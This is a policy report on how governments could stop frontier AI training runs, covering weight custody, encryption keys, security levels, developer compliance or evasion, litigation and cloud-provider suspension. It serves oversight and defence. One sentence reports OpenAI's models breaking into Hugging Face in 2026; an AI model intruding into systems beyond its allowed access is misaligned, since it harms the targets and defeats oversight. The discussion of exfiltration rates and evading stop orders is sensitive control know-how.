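To freeze an account, an administrator removes everyone's permission to read, copy or delete its files. This is quick and reversible, and it keeps the evidence in place. But freezing the account during training prevents the job from writing its last checkpoint, so it would be better to block copying to other accounts first and lock the files once the job has ended. When the developer owns the storage, the people who apply the freeze can also lift it.

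Moving all the files to the government instead would take much longer. If the training run for a trillion-weight model left 360 full checkpoints, the number K2's developers saved, they would occupy about 5,000 terabytes and take 47 days to send at 10 gigabits a second. Officials in a hurry would have to lock most of the files where they are or seize the drives.

Disabling encryption keys is faster, because an encrypted file is useless without its key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. RAND expects even moderately secure developers to keep all their keys in a key management system. Disabling a key there locks every copy that depends on it, including backups that officials haven't found, which none of the other methods can do. The government could also take the key and remove it from the developer's system so that the developer's staff couldn't re-enable it.

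However, serving machines have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a machine that has already loaded a model can keep running it after the key is gone. Someone has to restart those machines too. Confidential computing would partly address this by keeping the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware and releasing the key only to approved software. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production.

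Confidential computing still had weaknesses in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host machine's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial products don't defend against physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which the field has not yet built, eighth.

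Limiting outbound traffic slows theft because the files are so large. At 10 megabits a second, copying out the example weights would take 18.5 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building that are the only ones with direct access to the weights. Hardware around the enclave would enforce the limit, so even an intruder who had taken over the software could not exceed it.

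It is hard to set a low limit on a busy service. A model that produces a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second, enough to carry the example weights in less than six days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether rate limits work and how much they interfere with legitimate use.

A halted run needs to send out almost no data, so the limit on outbound transfers could be much lower during a stop than during training, with little disruption to the developer. Thiergart and colleagues would require encrypted physical drives for any transfer above an enclave's limit, and they acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. That wouldn't matter during a pause, because the sites have no updates to exchange. The remaining risk is that someone could carry a drive off site, which a network limit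 can't prevent.

Joint custody means nobody can open the files alone. If the key is a number *K*, the developer can generate a random number *A*, keep it, and give an outside custodian *B* = *K* − *A*. With modular arithmetic, neither number alone reveals anything about *K*, but adding them recovers it. Other schemes split the key into three shares, any two of which recover it, so the files can still be opened if one share is lost. The original key has to be erased, and inspectors can't easily confirm that nobody kept a copy.

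Developers already use a weaker version of this. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to its weights, and the draft standard includes the same rule. Both people can be the developer's employees, though, so under a stop order one of the shares would have to go to someone outside the company. According to the general federal guidance behind the draft, requiring two approvals can be risky when an immediate response is needed for safety. Officials could avoid this problem by requiring two people to reopen the files but only one to lock them.

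Shared keys would also work for the exempt safety tests described earlier, since the custodian could contribute its key share for one approved test at a time. Anthropic has a prototype running on its production systems that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It might help an inspector confirm which model a test used, but only if the inspector could trust the developer's checking software.

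### How well developers protect weights now

Blocking a developer's access to a model achieves little if someone else can steal the model. RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, and encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, and monitoring of copies |
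| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, and software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND wrote these levels to prevent theft from a developer, so they are an imperfect guide to whether a government could keep a model away from the developer's own leaders. Some of the measures help with both. At SL2, RAND calls it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which officials would also need to find them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including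 the chief executive. The leaders of a developer that managed this would find it hard to hide a copy.

No developer is known to be near the top of the scale. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. This was a personal estimate based on informal contact with the companies. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch criticizes it for making no firm commitment.

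Anthropic has published more detail. In May 2025 it announced over 100 controls, including preliminary limits on outbound traffic, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these protections are still not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and the company says no frontier developer meets that higher standard. The report lists ten controls but redacts its caveats on six. Anthropic's protections therefore seem closest to SL3, except against insiders.

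That gap matters for a stop order because an engineer who opposes the order may already have legitimate access and know how the monitoring works. Handing the files to the government might not make them safer either. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and a single official store of halted models would be an obvious target.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let developers activate it within six months of deciding to. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it did not yet have equally strict physical security for them. Its broader program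 of security improvements has a target date of July 1, 2027.

### Deletion and the duty to preserve evidence

Deleting the copies would prevent anyone from stealing or reusing them, but it would also remove evidence that investigators may need. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a duty to preserve weights, and US law already makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. Companies must also keep material relevant to any lawsuit they expect, and a contested stop order might well lead to one.

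The developer may need the model as much as the government does, because it may have to repeat the government's tests to show that the order was based on a mistake. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days and then lapse, so if everything were deleted in the first week, the developer could permanently lose a model whose training the government had no grounds to stop.

Officials could resolve most of this conflict by locking everything first and deleting later. Once the developer's legal challenges had ended, they could keep one complete set of evidence on disconnected storage, under a shared key, and supervise the deletion of the rest. The contents of that set would depend on the investigation. The final weights may be enough to reproduce a model's behavior, but finding out when a fault arose would also require earlier checkpoints, the training code and the logs.

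When the files go into custody, both sides can record a hash of each one, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Recalculating the hash later shows whether anyone has altered the file, but not whether anyone has copied it.

To delete the checkpoints and weights, engineers could overwrite the storage or destroy the encryption keys. Destroying the keys would make even forgotten backups unreadable, but only if no one could recover the keys. Many companies keep a way to recover keys in case of accidents, which RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) rules out. Inspectors could still confirm only the deletion of copies they knew about, though they might learn of others from storage logs or staff.

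### Copies and knowledge beyond custody

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them, and Barnett and colleagues think it then becomes very hard to prevent people from using the model. Taking custody of an unreleased successor's weights could still keep that model out of circulation, but this is less useful if another developer has published a comparable one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's published models are narrowing the country's gap with the United States.

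An earlier theft has much the same effect, except that officials may not know about it. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024, in incidents at Meta and Mistral. RAND also warns that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed counting the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. With prompt reports, officials would at least know when locking up the developer's copies could no longer contain a model.

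Competitors can also obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A stop order would cut off new outputs but would not affect the models competitors have already trained. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as developers make distillation harder.

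A custodian also can't secure what the staff remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that, unlike weights, the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and that someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. People who leave knowing these techniques still need a large cluster to repeat the training, but better techniques can reduce the computation. If they halved it, the 116-day example run would take 58 days on the same machines.

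## Whether a developer would comply, sue or evade

The developer's own engineers can end jobs, withdraw access and lock files fastest. Whether they do so depends on how the company's leaders respond to the order, and those leaders have more options than obeying or refusing. No frontier developer is known to have received an order to stop training, so the evidence on how one would respond comes from what companies have said, their disputes with the US government in 2026, and pauses they chose to make.

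| Response | Why a developer might choose it | What officials would see |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Its leaders accept that there is a danger, or fear losing customers and government approval | Quick confirmation, a list of jobs and copies, and access for inspectors |
| Narrow compliance | The wording of the order leaves valuable work untouched | The named job ends, and its machines and staff move to similar work |
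| Compliance while suing | It expects to win, and can resume where it left off | The job ends, and a court filing follows within days |
| Delay | Each extra day brings the model closer to completion | Requests for clarification, technical difficulties and partial shutdowns |
| Concealment | It thinks inspectors won't find a small remaining operation | Apparent compliance, with gaps in the logs or the inventory |
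| Relocation | It can use hardware beyond the government's reach | Large data transfers and new contracts for foreign computing |

On the first day, officials may not be able to tell several of these responses apart. A willing developer still searching for copies and an unwilling one stalling would both report technical difficulties. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a technical defect that caused a violation would not count against a company that corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This would protect companies that make honest mistakes, but a developer could also use it to excuse a serving job it had deliberately left running.

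Even if a developer complies fully, some copies of its models may stay in use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down its models once they are running on the Defense Department's systems. The company could tell officials about these copies, but the department would have to shut them down itself.

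### Reasons to comply

Leading developers say they accept some government power to stop unsafe AI. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic set out options that include banning a developer from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restricting models already in use. None of the options would halt a training run. To prevent abuse, the government might have to ask a court to impose these restrictions. If a catastrophe were imminent, the government could act first, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it.

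OpenAI's position changed within a few months. In early June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was preparing to ask Congress not to require government approval of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By July 29 he supported legislation to slow AI development, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

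A company can support such a power in principle and still resist a particular use of it. Altman told reporters in July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A developer that received an unexplained order could argue that the process did not meet those conditions.

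OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of whether it would comply than its statements are. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed without a binding order, made changes during the talks and released the model publicly on July 9, about two weeks later. However, the request came while Anthropic's models were still suspended, so OpenAI had just seen what might happen if it refused.

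Developers also depend on customers who don't want trouble with the government. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had reason to stress the harm in court, but its customers began to react before any judge ruled on whether the announcement was lawful.

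The government's reliance on a model gives the developer some leverage. President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Officials might be just as reluctant to shut down a model that the military was using.

### What defiance would cost

The fines in the two House bills would be heavy for a small company and much lighter for a leading one. The smallest developer the AI Kill Switch Act would cover earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, less than the ordinary fine of $2 million. The Act's fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, and a developer with more annual revenue than that would earn more each day than it owed. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for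 violations.

Revenue is a poor yardstick for a training run, however, because the developer can go on selling its existing models while the run is stopped. It is more useful to compare the fine with the cost of obeying. Suppose an accelerator costs $2 an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration. Leaving 100,000 of them idle then costs

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, about twice the daily cost of leaving the machines idle. The developer would avoid most of that cost if the order let it use the machines for other work. The maximum fine is therefore larger than the direct cost of a pause, but it may be smaller than the value of finishing a powerful model before a competitor does.

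Fines may also come too late. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could impose one only after giving the developer notice and a chance for a hearing, and a run close to completion might finish before then. But officials could refer a violation to the Attorney General while it was happening or before it began, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to intervene. A developer that disobeyed the court would risk being held in contempt.

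The FRONTIER Act allows up to 10 years in prison for willful violations. That could make executives more cautious than their company's finances would suggest, because the company can't serve a prison sentence for them the way it can pay a fine. The AI Kill Switch Act has only civil penalties.

### How fast a court could lift an order

A developer that sues will want the court to block the stop order while the case continues. The fastest way is a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation until a judge can hear both sides. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant one on the day the developer asks, and can do so before hearing from the government if the developer shows that it would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm. A restraining order issued before the government is heard lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

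The next step is usually a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. The judge hears from both sides and considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and what the public interest requires. Under either kind of court order, the developer could restart a paused run within minutes if its machines were still available.

Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon shows how long these steps can take. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic let a deadline pass, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary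 might use the supplier for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency request | March 9 | March 11 |
| Response to the request | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Ruling on the case | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

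Judge Rita Lin (2026) delayed her California injunction by seven days. On that timetable, a developer that had stopped a run could have restarted it 24 days after suing, a delay of about 58 million accelerator-hours on the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators. On the Washington timetable, the run would have stayed stopped throughout. Both final rulings took longer than the 116 days the example run would need, so the first emergency ruling might matter more to a developer than the final one.

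In April, the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same argument could count against a developer whose run the government had paused, since most of its losses would be financial. But that case concerned military purchasing, where the government has more freedom than it does when forbidding a company to do its own work. Lin gave the government less leeway on the ground that the February measures went beyond ordinary contracting decisions.

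Her August ruling also shows what weakens the government in court. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. The government had not given Anthropic a hearing beforehand or shown that the matter was too urgent for one. Officials would have a much stronger case if they recorded their evidence of an imminent danger before serving a stop order.

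Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days. It would probably also have to ask the court to suspend the order. Anthropic made a similar request in March and waited 28 days for an answer. The full court might overturn the September ruling in Anthropic's case. Anthropic asked it to rehear the case on October 13, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

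Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer will sue over restrictions it considers unlawful, but it isn't an example of a company refusing to stop. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to allow more uses of its models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The legal case against the June order

In June, Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of the written order. The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued. Officials therefore can't assume that a developer's compliance will protect an order from legal challenge.

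The main legal objection is that using a model may not be an export. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The firm also notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

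The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology by making distillation possible. The Harvard essay argues against this by comparison with other software. The export rules don't treat sharing the runnable version of a program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

This objection is much weaker for weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself. But American engineers could continue the training even under a valid export order.

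A developer could also dispute whether its model is dangerous enough. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible criteria: whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and whether it has a sensitive ability at all. The second would cover nearly every frontier model. The government has not published a standard linking test results to restrictions, so each side can argue for the criterion that favors it.

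Anthropic probably responded differently in March and June because the terms for ending the two disputes differed. In March, a settlement would have required it to give up limits it considered essential to its purpose. In June, it could end the suspension by improving its safeguards, and it had both models back in 18 days, about as long as the California court took to issue its first ruling. A developer is more likely to negotiate over a stop order if it can meet the conditions for lifting the order.

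### Concealment and relocation

A continued training run would be much harder to hide than continued use of a finished model, because training needs enormous amounts of electricity and a large staff. Hiding either would also turn a legal dispute the developer might win into a deliberate violation. Concealment is therefore most tempting when the remaining operation is small and the developer expects to lose in court.

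The Pentagon litigation contains the most direct accusation that a frontier developer might act covertly. Officials feared that Anthropic would alter its models to prevent military uses it opposed. In September, the appeals court's majority said the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" this (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin, ruling under a different law, found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had abandoned its claim that the company had secret access to models it had delivered. The litigation suggests that officials could win in court because of what they feared a developer might do, though it provides no example of evasion.

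A developer might instead move the work abroad. Sending the checkpoint would be easier than resuming the run, which would require a foreign cluster of similar size and engineers to operate it. A company that already used large sites in several countries would have a considerable advantage. A developer might also be free to send the weights abroad if it acted early enough, because in May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a rule that would have put weights on its list of controlled items. To use the approach it took in June, the department would have to send the developer a letter before the weights left the country.

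### Staff, competitors and belief in the danger

Executives need engineers to carry out whatever response they choose. One administrator with the right access may be able to end a run, but continuing it secretly for weeks would require many people to cooperate and stay silent. Any of them could report it, and anyone who knowingly helped would risk penalties of their own under the FRONTIER Act.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the Washington case. In California, 38 people from major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Engineers like these might help carry out a stop order if the evidence of danger convinced them, but might resist one that looked like punishment for criticizing the government.

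Competition gives even a worried developer a reason to resist. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and a company that stopped training alone could lose customers and technical ground just as quickly. An order covering every comparable run in the country would remove much of that disadvantage. Anthropic's framework would hold equally capable models to the same standards. Lehane also wants compatible rules abroad, because a domestic order leaves foreign competitors free to continue.

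Developers seem more willing to slow down when they believe the danger is real. In 2023 Altman criticized a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said developers might have to slow down, according to Forkast. OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic, which saw little danger in the June jailbreak, insisted on a binding order. OpenAI was also under political pressure in July, so its change of course can't be attributed to belief alone. Still, officials would probably get faster cooperation by showing a developer convincing evidence than by asking it to trust them.

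### From withdrawing a product to abandoning a run

OpenAI's summer pause went further than a product withdrawal because it affected models still in training, though only some aspects of training stopped (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On August 18, the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Postponing a run that has not begun wastes no computation, and OpenAI could choose when to start it. The pause shows that a leading developer will delay important training when its own managers are worried, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would give up a half-finished run because a government was worried.

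The difference between a pause and a termination matters a great deal here. A pause would cost the developer mainly time, whereas deleting everything halfway through the example run would waste the 139 million accelerator-hours calculated earlier. At the illustrative $2 an hour, that is

139 million × $2 = $278 million,

or nearly 28 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single violation. A developer that readily accepted a pause might therefore fight a termination, and officials can't infer from the compliance they saw in June that it would delete a valuable checkpoint.

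A developer would be most tempted to delay complying near the end of a training run. If it ignored an order to pause with five days left, it would risk $50 million in fines for one violation, when the run had already cost more than $500 million at the same hourly price. In return it would have a finished model instead of a checkpoint that the government might never let it use.

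## Suspending workloads through cloud providers

If a developer refuses or delays a stop order and is training on rented machines, the cloud provider can stop the run by switching them off, without the developer's help. No provider is known to have done this to a frontier training run, although the commands it would use are ordinary.

### Which developers rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The other three leading American developers mostly use hardware owned by their parent companies.

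| Developer | Who owns most of its hardware | Outside providers | H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud providers | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) |
| Anthropic | Cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | SpaceX, which rents accelerators to Google | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) |
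| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Oracle | 0.64 million (0.59 to 0.79) |

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, about four-fifths of it with Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Developers also use smaller specialist providers such as CoreWeave, whose customers include nine of the ten leading model developers, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*.

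At the end of 2025, the two renters' share of the five developers' computing was

(1.74 + 1.19) ÷ (1.74 + 1.19 + 1.58 + 1.00 + 0.64) = 2.93 ÷ 6.15 = 48%.

The estimates are rough, so the true share could be ten percentage points higher or lower. They also include the machines that serve customers. Developers don't publish a figure for training alone, but research accounted for about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving its models.

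The renters' share has probably passed half since then. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which moved about 280,000 H100 equivalents from a developer that uses its own machines to one that rents. Cloud providers could therefore suspend roughly half of frontier training by American developers.

This route adds little for a run on Google's, Meta's or SpaceX's own machines. Google's cloud division could cut off Anthropic, but officials who wanted it to cut off Google DeepMind would be asking the same executives who are in charge of DeepMind.

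The cloud provider that contracts with the developer doesn't always own the hardware. When Microsoft couldn't add accelerators fast enough for OpenAI, it leased capacity from CoreWeave, according to TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race*. To stop a job on machines like these, officials might need Microsoft to suspend the accounts and CoreWeave to shut down the hardware.

### From the account to the machines

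Providers already suspend customers over unpaid bills and hijacked accounts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a draft rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, lists suspending or closing an account among the ordinary responses to suspected hacking. To stop a training run, a provider would probably take six steps:

1. Find the customer's accounts. A large developer has many, and some may be in the name of a subsidiary or contractor.
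2. Block new capacity, so that the customer can't start any more machines.
3. Suspend access by disabling the credentials that the developer's staff and software use to give commands to the control plane.
4. Stop the machines that are running the job.
5. Close the network paths from the cluster to the internet and to the developer's other sites.
6. Freeze the storage that holds the checkpoints.

Suspending the developer's access doesn't stop a run by itself. A job needs the control plane to start or replace machines, but not to get from one training step to the next, so it could continue for hours until a machine failed and it had no spare. The provider has to stop the machines as well, and it has to block new capacity first, because the developer's recovery software would otherwise request replacements.

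Suspending access too early may also lock out engineers who were about to end the job properly. The provider can't save a usable checkpoint for them, because only the developer's software can record the state of the run. If the provider stops the machines, the developer loses any work done since the last checkpoint.

Officials who want a pause could avoid this loss by giving the developer a short deadline to end the job and having the provider stop the machines if the developer misses it. But even half an hour may be enough to copy out the weights, so the provider should block outbound transfers before the developer learns of the deadline.

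Each command takes seconds or minutes to issue, but getting approval would probably take longer. The provider's lawyers would want to read the order, and a senior manager would have to accept responsibility for cutting off a customer that pays billions of dollars a year.

### What the provider controls and sees

A provider's power over a run depends on what it rents out. The Commerce Department's draft distinguishes virtual machines, which divide one physical computer among several users, from dedicated or "bare-metal" machines, which only one customer uses. A developer can also lease a building and install its own computers.

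| Arrangement | What the provider controls | What it can see | How it could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | The hardware, and the software that divides it among customers | How busy each machine is, its network traffic and its power use | Stop the customer's virtual machines and leave other customers' running |
| Dedicated cluster | The hardware, the internal network and remote power switches | Network traffic, power use and hardware faults | Switch the machines off remotely, or disconnect them from one another |
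| Leased building | The space, cooling and power supply | The site's total power use | Cut the power or keep the tenant's staff out |

TeleGeography explains that virtualization slows large training jobs, so they tend to run on bare-metal machines. The developer controls the operating system and everything that runs on it on these machines, but the provider still controls the network between them. Cutting that network would halt a synchronized run within one step, but the machines would stay on with the latest weights in memory.

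A provider could use the power measurements described earlier to tell whether a dedicated cluster was training or serving. The readings come from the provider's own meters, so the developer can't easily falsify them, which gives the provider an advantage over an inspector at a site the developer owns.

The owner of a leased building has no control plane for the computers inside. To stop OpenAI's job at Abilene remotely, officials would therefore have to approach Oracle, which owns the computers. The Commerce Department's draft makes a similar distinction. In one of its examples, a company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers it keeps in another firm's building. That company has to report the training, but the building's owner does not.

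Providers also run some finished models themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may not have operational control over the machines that run them. These services took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Microsoft's equivalent service for OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own operations. An order to stop all use of a model would therefore have to cover the providers too.

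If a provider can't separate a developer's training from its other work, it may have to stop everything the developer runs at a site. The provider's other customers would hardly notice if the cluster were dedicated to one developer, but the developer's customers would. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or about

$16.28 billion ÷ 181 days = $90 million a day,

and roughly 80% of it came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. A provider that shut down all of Anthropic's machines to end one training run would interrupt the services those businesses were buying. To avoid this, officials could have the developer keep training and serving on separate machines and tell the provider which are which. A developer that hoped to escape an order would have a reason to mix them.

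### Rules on identifying customers

OpenAI and Anthropic sign their largest cloud contracts under their own names, so their providers know who they are. But a developer that wanted to restart a halted run in secret might rent machines through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. Officials would then need the provider to find out who was behind the account.

The Commerce Department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same. Customers whose owners were all American would be exempt once the provider had confirmed this, so officials would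 learn nothing from the rule about most domestic training.

Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Reports through a foreign reseller could take 30 days. A cluster of a million H100s, ten times the size of the one in the example, could finish the 116-day run in less than 12 days, before either deadline.

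The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit cloud providers from keeping a foreign person's account open if the Secretary found that the person was using American cloud services for malicious hacking. Providers would have 180 days to comply, which is far too long for an emergency. The example run could begin on the day of the decision and finish 64 days before the provider had to close the account.

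The rule was still a proposal in May 2026. The department wrote it to carry out two executive orders, one of which, Executive Order 14110, has since been rescinded.

A different rule on cloud access took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued it to stop foreign companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they can't import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows but does not end the earlier exclusion of cloud access from export controls.

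The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter or anyone transferring them knows that they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to

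12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s.

That is less than 1% of the cluster in the example. The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among connected buildings.

The new rule gives providers a strong reason to learn which companies are behind their accounts, but it doesn't give officials a way to halt a job quickly. Data centers that already served the affected customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". The rule also doesn't apply to American developers.

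On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

### Providers with a stake in the developer

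A cloud provider is rarely neutral. Amazon, for example, both hosts Anthropic and invests in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of its shares that normally has no votes. Such an investor can't use its shares to direct the company, but it would lose money if a stop order reduced the company's value.

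Some providers also depend on one or two developers for much of their income. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft and OpenAI were almost certainly the two customers that supplied 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for its capacity at Colossus. If all that capacity were suspended and Anthropic stopped paying, each day SpaceX would lose four times the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for one violation.

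Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending regardless of how much computing it uses. A provider would therefore still receive that money if Anthropic itself paused a run, but might not if the provider switched off the machines, because Anthropic could argue that it shouldn't have to pay for machines it couldn't use.

A provider is also less likely to suspend a customer on an informal request, such as a phone call from an official, because the customer may sue it for breach of contract. A binding written order would give the provider a much better defense, though this would depend on the contract and on whether the order was valid. The FRONTIER Act would help by making an order binding on a provider that knew about it.

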